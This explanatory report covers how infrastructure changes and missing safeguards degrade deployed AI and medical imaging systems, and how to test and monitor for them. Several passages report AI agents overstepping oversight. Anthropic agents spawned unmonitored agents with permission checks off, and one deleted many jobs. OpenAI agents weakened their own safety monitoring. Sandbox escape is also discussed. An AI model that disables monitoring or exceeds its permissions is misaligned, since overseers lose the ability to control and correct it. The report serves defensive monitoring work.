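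Companies risk being penalized for candor. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, and Anthropic says it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The lack of similar reports from rivals is therefore only weak evidence that their safeguards work better.

### Agents outside the monitors

In another incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. The monitoring did not cover these agents either, and one of them deleted many computing jobs.

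According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this. Because monitoring was missing, the accident went undetected at first, and Anthropic has no record that might have distinguished an honest mistake from misaligned conduct. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

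An AI system can also cause an infrastructure change. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring and that it had no "satisfying explanation" for this behavior, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Who noticed, and how soon

The Grok incidents changed what the model did, while the Anthropic incidents mainly involved missing protection.

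| Incident | Did the model's conduct change? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Yes, it raised a political topic in unrelated replies | Anyone on X could see the replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes, it posted extremist material | xAI saw the replies the next morning, and they were public |
| Anthropic's missing classifiers | No known change | Anthropic found the gap after eleven months |
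| Contractors' use of an API key | No known change | Someone outside Anthropic sent a tip |
| Anthropic's unmonitored agents | Unclear, but probably an ordinary mistake | An agent deleted a large number of jobs |

People tend to notice harmful conduct, whereas a missing safeguard may have no visible effect until someone exploits it. Anthropic's classifiers were off for about 500 times as long as Grok's old instructions were active. That comparison exaggerates the difference in how quickly such faults are noticed, because Grok was posting in public. If a private assistant had received the same instructions, each user would have seen only their own conversation, and the fault might have lasted much longer.

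The classifier gap was especially hard to notice because one flag disabled both the safeguard and its record of flagged traffic. An empty log could mean that nobody had asked for anything dangerous or that the classifier was off. The empty log should have looked suspicious here, since contractors were trying to provoke harmful answers on the same platforms. Deliberately triggering the classifier as a test would have exposed the fault. Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic found it.

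How a company classifies a failure can also affect who examines it. The August report defines misalignment as a property of "a specific computation performed by a model in a given context", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. A missing classifier could not meet that definition, though the July Grok replies could, and Anthropic reported the missing classifier in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the misalignment chapter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not cover the weapons chapter. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so by the time of publication.

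## Checks made when something changes

Many of the faults described so far began with a deliberate change, such as a new router setting, a prompt edit or a software update on a mammography machine. Engineers can test such a change before it reaches users, or while it reaches only a few of them.

### Recording what is running

A test result applies only to the combination of parts that the testers ran, so they need a versioned record of every layer. For the vacation assistant, this would list the system prompt, chat template, tokenizer, retrieval index, tool definitions, sampler settings, serving software, chip type and safeguard classifiers. The record is more reliable if software fills it in by computing each file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents change. The release program can then block any combination that nobody has tested, and any release that would search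 an index with a different embedding model from the one that built it.

A model's name is not precise enough for this purpose. The vLLM project tells people who run Kimi K2 to use copies whose chat templates are newer than a particular revision, because older copies have the same name but a template that breaks tool calls.

The record also has to describe what actually runs. In July 2025, other code added the old instructions to Grok's prompt, so a hash of the prompt file might not have changed, but a hash of the fixed instructions in the finished prompt would have. A record of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers would have needed separate entries for customers and contractors. The record still can't include changes that another company doesn't disclose, and it doesn't show whether a change matters.

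### Comparing what the model receives

An engineer can check the steps that process a request before it reaches the model's weights by saving the token IDs for a few hundred requests, running the same requests through the new software and comparing the IDs. If the change should not affect the prompt, any difference needs an explanation.

The engineer who repaired Kimi K2's tool calls used a related method. They built the prompt outside vLLM with the tokenizer's formatting function, then sent it to a lower-level interface that skips vLLM's formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. For the subtlest faults, the vLLM project recommends checking the token IDs.

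The comparison reveals a fault only if the test requests trigger it. One of the Kimi faults appeared only in conversations that already contained a tool call with no accompanying text. Anthropic's lost-reasoning bug would have shown up as missing tokens, but only in a test that resumed a session after an hour's break. The comparison also requires access to the tokens, which customers of a closed model may not have. It can't detect faults that occur after the input reaches the model, and it doesn't measure the effect of a difference. The two extra newlines OpenAI found, for example, turned out to be harmless.

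### Comparing the arithmetic

A numerical equivalence test sends identical tokens to the old and new serving stacks and compares the scores they assign to each possible next token. Both systems should receive the same text at every step, even if they would have generated different words. Otherwise one early difference changes the rest of the answer, and later scores are no longer comparable.

Different chips rarely give identical scores because they add numbers in different orders. Engineers therefore need a tolerance when comparing scores. They can set it by measuring the difference between two setups that already work well. They can check some properties without a tolerance. For example, at a temperature of zero, the sampler should never discard a token that clearly has the highest score. Anthropic's compiler bug broke this rule, but a test would have had to run the whole compiled program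 at many batch sizes to find it.

Only someone with the weights can run this test in full. A difference within the tolerance may still turn an occasional refusal into compliance, and the test does not cover faults in prompts or routing.

### Testing data formats and tools

A contract test checks that data or a tool still works the way the rest of the system requires. For a mammogram, the contract might specify the pixel size, the brightness scale and the machine software versions the model was tested on. The first image taken after the Scottish machines' update from version 1.7 to 1.8 would have failed such a test. Cloudflare could have checked its file for duplicate features, and for more than 200 features in total, before sending it out.

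Tool contracts need to cover meaning and effects as well as format. To catch the vacation tool's switch from days to hours, the operator needs to look up a test employee with a known balance. To catch the change to `delete_folder`, the operator has to delete a practice folder and then try to restore it.

These tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for. A tool owner's test server may also behave differently from the real one, and testing on the real one may be dangerous.

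### Testing the whole system

Tests of separate parts can miss faults that arise when the parts work together, so a safety evaluation should also test the production configuration, with the same router, prompt, tools and classifiers that users get. It should also access the system the way users do. For example, a test of Anthropic's classifiers would have revealed the gap only if it had been run from a contractor's account.

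The test environment can also be misconfigured. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models were told they had no internet access during cybersecurity tests, but a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup gave them access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox (the isolated computer environment) under close supervision and without internet access, and they must tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

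To check a change to the system prompt, engineers can remove one line at a time and rerun the tests, as Anthropic did when it investigated its word limits. A 30-line prompt needs 31 versions, including the complete one. Engineers may misjudge lines that interact unless they also test every pair of lines, which would add 435 versions.

### How many test items are enough?

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a change lowers this to 77%. A team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. If the team gives different questions to the old and new versions, the number it needs for each is approximately:

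n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.77. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 2,900 questions per version. With 500 per version, the team would detect the drop about one time in five.

| Change the team wants to detect | Test items per version |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% | 290 |
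| Accuracy falls from 80% to 77% | 2,900 |
| Accuracy falls from 80% to 79% | 25,600 |
| Harmful answers rise from 1% to 2% of dangerous requests | 2,300 |

The team can use fewer questions by giving both versions the same ones and counting only the answers that change. If 5% of all answers go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, about 610 questions are enough to detect the 3-point drop in accuracy. The reduction is smaller if answers often change by chance. If 11.5% get worse and 8.5% get better, the team needs about 1,740 questions to detect the same drop.

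Running many benchmarks also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of causing at least one. Tightening the level to 0.25% per test would bring the overall chance back to about 5%, but detecting the drop from 80% to 77% would then take about 5,600 questions per version.

A test that finds no significant drop doesn't prove there was none. If both versions score 80% on separate sets of 2,900 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is still about 2.1 percentage points.

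### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users, looks for problems and then extends it to more users. Rollback means returning everyone to the old version if something goes wrong.

Suppose a fault affects 0.25% of sessions, the upper limit OpenAI gave for its language-switching bug. The chance of seeing at least one case in n sessions is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 1,200 sessions. This assumes that sessions are independent and that someone recognizes the fault whenever it occurs. A slightly worse answer is harder to spot than a Korean phrase in an English answer. If reviewers recognize only one case in ten, they need about 12,000 sessions for the same 95% chance. Counting messages instead of users can also mislead, because sticky routing gave some people many bad answers and others none.

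A busy service could collect 1,200 sessions quickly but would miss a fault that appears only after an hour's break. Engineers therefore sometimes add a soak period, during which the new version runs for a limited group before wider release. The test servers also need enough traffic to produce the large batches that trigger some faults.

The release has to limit the effects of the change as well as the change itself. Cloudflare updated its database gradually but didn't limit the update's effects. Rolling back a change doesn't always work either. A new index may not work with the old embedding model, and a hospital may be unable to reinstall a detector it has removed. Restoring the old version of a tool won't recover files that the new version permanently deleted.

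### What the companies changed

After the Claude Code problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each affected model whenever it changes the product's system prompt, and to keep testing individual lines of the prompt. It also built software that makes prompt changes easier to review. Any change that might make the model less capable will get a soak period, more tests and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version instead of one with experimental features.

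These measures would probably have caught the harmful word limit, since a wider set of tests eventually revealed it. They are less certain to catch another bug like the one that deleted old reasoning, which was hard to reproduce even in public versions of Claude Code. The promised soak periods also depend on someone suspecting that a change could affect intelligence, and the promise doesn't mention refusals or safeguards.

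Anthropic's later measures deal more directly with safety. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and it automatically reviews infrastructure code before changes take effect. In April 2026 it also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. Those environments affect the weights, unlike the faults in this report, but the results are relevant to reviewing changes. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including wrong configurations. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

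After the Codex complaints, OpenAI addressed causes it had found, for example by removing the older machines. Anthropic's rules for prompt changes are instead meant to catch new causes.

### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Moonshot can't control the companies that run its downloadable Kimi models, so it tests them from outside. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. It combines precision, the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, with recall, the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made:

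F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other measure is the share of tool calls in the required format. Moonshot ran these tests for two Kimi models on November 15, 2025. The table shows a selection of hosts. It gives F1 scores only for those below the pass mark because Moonshot did not publish the others.

| Host | K2 0905: same decisions (pass mark 80%) | K2 0905: valid calls | K2 Thinking: same decisions (pass mark 73%) | K2 Thinking: valid calls |
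|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 100% | Pass | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | Pass | 100% | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | Pass | 96.7% | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| Together | Pass | 72.0% | Pass | 84.6% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% | Not listed | Not listed |

The two measures catch different faults. Every call from Groq had the right format, but the model called tools on noticeably different requests. Together's decisions were acceptable, but more than a quarter of its calls had invalid formats. Providers that did well with one model didn't always do well with the next. Chutes passed with K2 0905 but made 3,657 tool calls with K2 Thinking, almost twice as many as Moonshot's own service.

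The pass marks are below 100% because the model's answers vary by chance. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the average F1 score was 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. NovitaAI's 72.2% is therefore a narrow failure, while Nebius's 50.6% is hard to explain by chance.

Some of the remaining differences come from protections that Moonshot adds around the weights. After the template repairs, the engineer's vLLM setup scored 83.6% for its decisions, about the same as Moonshot's average, but 318 of its 1,325 calls were invalid. According to vLLM, the model sometimes called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with an "Enforcer", which limits the sampler to tokens that fit the tools in the current request.

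Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also promotes the company's own service as better at tool calls. But Moonshot released the test program and half of the test requests, so others can check much of the work. It reached many hosts through OpenRouter, an intermediary that could have introduced some faults of its own.

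Moonshot AI has since added tests of settings, image processing, long answers and programming. It also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release. None of the six tests it lists measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a template that makes the model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

### Who has to test again?

The law places most duties on the company that sells the AI product, even though another company may have made the change.

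In the United States, the manufacturer of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the product. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application each time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may need new approval.

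Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, a plan may cover images from new makes, models or versions of a scanner, as well as updated operating systems and cloud services. The manufacturer should set pass marks in advance and compare the changed product with both the original and the latest version. Comparing it with the original helps because small losses can accumulate. If five updates each lower accuracy by one percentage point, each might look acceptable on its own, but the total loss is five points.

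The plan covers changes that the AI's manufacturer makes to its own product. If a scanner company releases an update, the guidance does not require it to warn AI companies whose products read the images. Kheiron could have planned for new versions of Hologic's software, but it would still have needed to find out that one was in use.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system already on the market or in use needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. These rules do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them in July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards. The rules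 will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where this definition works badly. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, following a plan declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the estimates now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

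The Act does little to ensure that the affected company finds out. According to Schnurr, it doesn't appear to require an outside company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The closest it comes to a duty for tool owners is requiring suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to sign a written agreement on information and technical help, which could include advance notice of API changes. It is less clear that a scanner would count as a component of the AI system that reads its images. But the provider must monitor its own system after sale, so it might discover the effects later.

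These rules usually don't cover a general assistant unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. If the owner of the vacation tool changes its API, neither the FDA's guidance nor the rules on substantial modification would require anyone to retest the assistant. The operator would have to get that protection by contract.

Five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand give the clearest advice on equipment. Their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), recommends that hospitals test an AI product on local images before using it, repeat the test after relevant changes to the product or the equipment used with it, and check performance at least once a year. This gives the responsibility to hospitals, which are the most likely to know about a scanner update, but the advice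 has no legal force of its own.

The statement's main example seems to get the cause wrong. It describes a breast-screening product whose recall rate shifted after "an update of the AI tool". This appears to refer to the Scottish study, in which the mammography machines were updated and the AI product stayed the same. The cause affects which test a hospital should run. The statement suggests rerunning a product on a fixed set of stored cases, which can reveal a change in the AI software. But images stored before the machines were updated can't show how the product handles images taken afterwards.

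### The cost of testing everything

Repeating every test after every change would be extremely expensive. A host with three types of chip, four system prompts and five versions of a tool has 60 combinations, so running one 2,900-question benchmark on all of them would require 174,000 answers. Hospitals may also have to wait months for enough diagnoses to repeat a test. Strict rules could also discourage useful updates, including security repairs. Schnurr makes a similar argument for keeping routine changes outside the rules on substantial modification. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable.

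EU product guidance lets a company skip tests of aspects that a change doesn't affect. This saves a lot of work when the parts are separate, as with a new label on a machine. The guidance is harder to apply to AI systems, because engineers often can't tell in advance which behaviors a change will affect. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial one.

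Testing in proportion to risk is better than testing everything equally. Brady and colleagues propose judging an error by how often it occurs, whether people would notice it, whether they could correct it and how much harm it would do. By this standard, the new default in `delete_folder` deserves thorough testing, because nobody can correct the errors it causes.

The weakness of this approach is that people have to estimate the risk before they see the results. Anthropic's load-balancing change looked routine, and the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts included some under the heading "Formatting". Judging a change by what it could affect is safer than judging it by how small it looks. A one-word edit to a flag that controls safeguards should get a full safety evaluation, while a spelling change in a help message might need only a token comparison and a few sample answers.

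Some checks are also cheap enough to run on almost every change. Moonshot AI says its full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. That is 240 chip-hours, which would cost about $720 at a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour. A commercial host could easily afford to run the full set for each major software release, and Moonshot's five-minute image test for much smaller ones.

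## Monitoring a system while it runs

Checks before a release only help if someone knows a change is coming. A technician may rename a type of scan, or a host may replace its serving software, without telling the people who depend on the model. Those people then have to notice the effects in the running system. The fastest signals can reveal a problem within minutes but give little evidence about harm. The best evidence of harm, such as a confirmed diagnosis, may take years to arrive.

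### Counting the runs

The simplest check is whether the model is still processing inputs. An operator counts the runs in each hour, day or week and compares the count with its usual range. On a busy service, a complete stop stands out within minutes.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms it developed in-house. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of a fault when radiologists asked about missing results.

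A weekly email of run counts and a set of control charts showed that the weekly count for two of the algorithms had fallen to zero. One of them maps nerve pathways on MRI scans. Someone had changed the description of the scan series in the image header, so Mayo's routing rules no longer recognized the right images. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until engineers updated the rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiation treatment. Its scans still had the expected descriptions, but a change in the technical architecture kept them from reaching it. Mayo retired that algorithm because it already had an alternative.

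Each algorithm needs its own count. These two normally ran 29 and 32 times a week, while one that measures body composition ran 8,158 times, so a combined total would hardly have changed. But very small counts are hard to interpret. If an algorithm averages three runs a week, as one of Mayo's does, about 5% of weeks will have none by chance.

A partial loss is harder to notice than a complete stop. In the Scottish screening trial, 29.1% of eligible women's images never reached the AI. The clearest sign would have been a gap between the number of AI runs and the number of women screened. Run counts can't be used to check whether the results are right.

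### New equipment and new versions

A program can raise an alarm on the first image whose header lists an unfamiliar scanner model or software version. Mayo has alerts for new scanner models and for image settings outside the range seen before. The operator of a language model can do much the same by logging a hash of every tool definition, prompt and template, along with any version code the host returns.

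An alert triggered by a recorded change is fast because it doesn't depend on any statistics, but it shows only that something has changed. Most updates are harmless, and staff who receive dozens of alerts will start to ignore them. A sensible response to an alert is to look more closely at the next few hundred outputs. Alerts also miss changes that nobody records. For example, CT headers may not show which reconstruction the scanner used, and a host may update its software without changing the model's name.

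### Comparing new inputs with old ones

If the header shows nothing unusual, a monitor can compare the images themselves. Mayo uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares one measurement at a time, such as average brightness. For every possible brightness, the test finds the share of old images and the share of new images at or below that level. The result is the largest gap between the two shares.

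Suppose 60% of last month's images have a brightness of 100 or less, compared with 35% of this week's, and the gap is smaller at every other level. The largest gap is then 0.25. With 100 images in each group, chance alone produces a gap larger than about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the monitor would raise an alarm. It would miss a change that blurred the images but left each image's average brightness the same.

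Maximum mean discrepancy compares many measurements at once. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a formula scores how similar any two lists are. The monitor then calculates:

discrepancy = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, new images resemble old ones as much as old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.50 and 0.54 within the two groups and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.14. To judge whether that is large, the software shuffles the images between the groups hundreds of times and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as high.

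Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried this method on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, though with a delay, while the area under the ROC curve for their diagnostic model stayed fairly stable. The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially. The test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 the increase had to reach 30%, a difference the researchers could not explain.

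With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it never detected any of the increases tested. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

These results are only indirect evidence about equipment, because the changes were in the patients and the researchers had kept only images from the ten most commonly used machines. A new scanner or a software update may be easier to detect because it can alter every image.

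### Alarms without harm

A detectable change isn't necessarily harmful. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two public diagnostic models on the altered images. They compared 200 images from before and after each change. Alarms based on the models' internal representations of the images went off in 97% of cases, and alarms based on the models' output scores in 52%. Both had false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on unaltered images.

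The researchers then changed the internal representations in a direction that the last layer of each model ignores, so the outputs stayed the same apart from tiny rounding errors. The representation alarm still went off all six times, while the output alarm never did. The representation alarm had detected a real change, but one that could not have affected any diagnosis.

No signal was best at predicting every kind of harm. The average shift in the models' probabilities best predicted how much less accurate those probabilities had become. A signal from the internal representations best predicted the loss in the models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The probability shift predicted that loss less well than simply assuming an average loss. The alterations were artificial, and neither model met the accuracy standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. Two further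 models met a somewhat lower standard and gave the same main result.

This complicates the lesson that Kore and colleagues draw from COVID-19. They treat the stable area under the curve as a weakness of monitoring performance, but if the model was as useful as before, the input tests may have raised an unnecessary alarm. However, the area would also stay the same if every score rose by the same amount, and the decision threshold would then no longer fit. Their study is a good argument for using both kinds of monitoring, but it doesn't show that input tests find more harm.

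Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used input monitoring to pick out individual images. Their software flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artifacts. These flags could help staff decide which images to retake. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag roughly the top tenth of images, so a similar share would be flagged on an ordinary day. Only a rise in that share could reveal an equipment change.

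### A control chart for outputs

A clinic can also track how often the model recommends a recall, without waiting to learn who is ill. A control chart plots this rate for each batch of patients and raises an alarm when it goes outside limits that chance would rarely exceed. The usual limits are three standard deviations (three sigma) from the baseline:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the baseline rate and n is the number of patients in a batch. With a baseline recall rate of 11% and batches of 100 screens, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points, so the limits are about 2% and 20%. An alarm goes off if the model recalls at least 21 women or at most one. If an equipment update raises the true rate to 30%, the first full batch will trigger an alarm about 98% of the time. If nothing has changed, the upper limit will cause a false alarm about once in 380 batches.

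| True recall rate after the change | Chance of an alarm per batch of 100 | Chance of an alarm per batch of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 13% | 2% | 6% |
| 3% | 19% | Almost 100% |

Small batches are likely to miss the fall to 3%, which is the more dangerous shift because it corresponds to the hypothetical upgrade that nearly tripled the number of missed cancers. At a site that screens 250 women a week, a batch of 100 takes about two working days and a batch of 400 just over a week and a half. The clinic can run both charts at once.

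Small, lasting changes need a different chart, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running total of the difference between the actual and expected number of recalls. If the rate rises from 11% to 13%, each batch of 100 adds two extra recalls on average. After 25 batches the total will average 50, about three times the variation expected from chance. The ordinary chart with batches of 100 would take 58 batches on average to raise an alarm.

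Luis and colleagues used CUSUM charts, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to look for a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding reported by two commercial chest X-ray products. Most findings were stable, but four triggered alarms, including an increase in one product's reports of a mass in the center of the chest. Some of these alarms may be due to chance, because the researchers ran many charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The study used stored images, and its first listed affiliation is Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

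A chart alone can't show whether the equipment or the patients changed. Comparing the AI with human readers helps distinguish the two, as it did in Scotland. A clinic that aligns its scores automatically has to chart the original scores. Even then, the chart wouldn't show a fault that produced the right number of recalls but for the wrong women.

The operator of a language model can chart refusals, tool calls, answer length and unexpected languages. Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, which any chart of scores would have shown almost at once. The stray Thai in some of Claude's answers would have been harder to spot in a service with users worldwide, unless the chart compared each answer's language with the question's.

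### Asking a language model the same questions again

Users' requests vary from day to day, so a rise in refusals may only mean people are asking for different things. A probe set avoids this problem because its inputs stay the same. The outputs still vary by chance, so the operator needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two groups of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) adapted maximum mean discrepancy to check whether a live service's answers differ from those of a trusted source, such as a local copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. They collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the trusted source, then repeat the prompts on the live service. The test counts two answers as similar if they have the same character or token in many of the same positions. In simulations, it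 had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or a hidden watermark. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints (a particular model at a particular host) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity endpoint failed the test, and every Together endpoint passed. Liang is a co-founder of Together, although the paper reports that the researchers shared nothing with any of the hosts before publication.

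Each test cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describes a method that reduces this to 14 cents. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities, which show how likely each of the leading candidates was. They average these values over several requests because rounding makes them fluctuate. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at several hosts, including nine across the 14 endpoints at Fireworks, though the method does not show what caused them.

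Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes their method, which doesn't need log-probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model's scores can make it return the same one every time. To find such prompts, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most services, and the monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

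An operator who can run the model locally can also check where each token from the hosted service ranks in the local copy's probabilities, a method that *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by adding up evidence over time in a way that lets the operator check the total at any time. It also keeps the same prompts after a change, whereas almost-tied prompts may need replacing.

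Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what the monitoring is for. *KBF* (2026) found that four other methods wrongly reported a different model when a service had only added a role prompt, changed the temperature or turned on retrieval. Its own method did not flag these changes in the main tests. That is useful to a customer who suspects that a host has secretly substituted a cheaper model. But someone monitoring infrastructure wants to know about those changes. A method designed to ignore prompt edits could have missed the instructions that set off Grok's posts in July 2025.

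Probes also have to take the same route as ordinary requests. During Anthropic's routing fault, at least one of ten probes would have had an 8% chance of reaching a wrong server when the fault affected 0.8% of requests, and an 83% chance in the worst hour. Repeatedly sending a one-letter prompt would not trigger a bug like the one that deleted Claude Code's old reasoning.

### Rare behavior behind an unchanged average

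Gao and colleagues found that the size of a statistical difference was only a moderate guide to quality, accounting for about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed on a programming test. Safety is even harder to judge, because the most serious failures may be too rare to affect an average.

Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful test requests both before and after an update. Its refusal rate is still 95%, but the model would be more dangerous if it now answered five requests about nerve agents that it used to refuse, and refused five about picking locks that it used to answer.

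Kore and colleagues found a milder version of this in medical imaging. When they changed the share of patients from particular hospitals, their model's average scores across 14 findings moved by less than 3%, while scores for some individual diseases moved more. Operators should therefore chart the most serious categories separately and investigate each new failure in them. Because answers vary by chance, they should repeat the failed request several times before concluding that the system has changed.

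Separate charts don't help if the probe set never triggers the behavior. A fault that produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests would probably not show up among 250 probe answers, and one that depends on unusual wording or a long conversation might never appear.

### Fake violations

An empty safeguard log can mean that there were no violations or that the classifier or the logging system has failed. To find out which, an operator can regularly send test messages that the classifier should block, then check that each one was blocked and logged. A separate program should raise the alarm if an expected log entry is missing, since a broken logging system can't be relied on to report its own failure.

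The test messages have to come from every type of account. An hourly test from a contractor's account could have revealed Anthropic's gap almost at once.

The operator can test the classifier with a harmless code phrase that it always treats as a violation. This is safer than sending a dangerous request, which the model might answer if the classifier has failed. Antivirus scanners have long been tested the same way, with a harmless file they are meant to report as a virus. This test shows only that the classifier is connected, so the operator also needs to run occasional tests with realistic requests in a closed environment.

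Test messages should look like ordinary traffic to the router. If a special flag marks them as internal, they may take a different path from users' messages, as the contractors' messages did at Anthropic. The method also misses any group of accounts that nobody has listed.

### People who check a sample

Human reviewers can recognize mistakes that nobody designed a test to find. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI product, because many of their projects were still in early trials. The most common check was to compare the AI's results on old cases with the radiologists' reports. This is simple but slow, and the interviewees had mostly done it before launch.

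Some products have a button for radiologists to agree or disagree with the AI. One interviewee objected that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and not when it is right, so the clicks can't be used to calculate an error rate. Reviewing a random sample of cases avoids that bias. Most interviewees also complained that they had too little time and money for monitoring, and one said that the supplier had not suggested how to do it.

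Chow and colleagues chose radiologists who had experience with AI or an interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of them. So the results can't show how common monitoring is, and departments with less interest in AI may well monitor their systems less.

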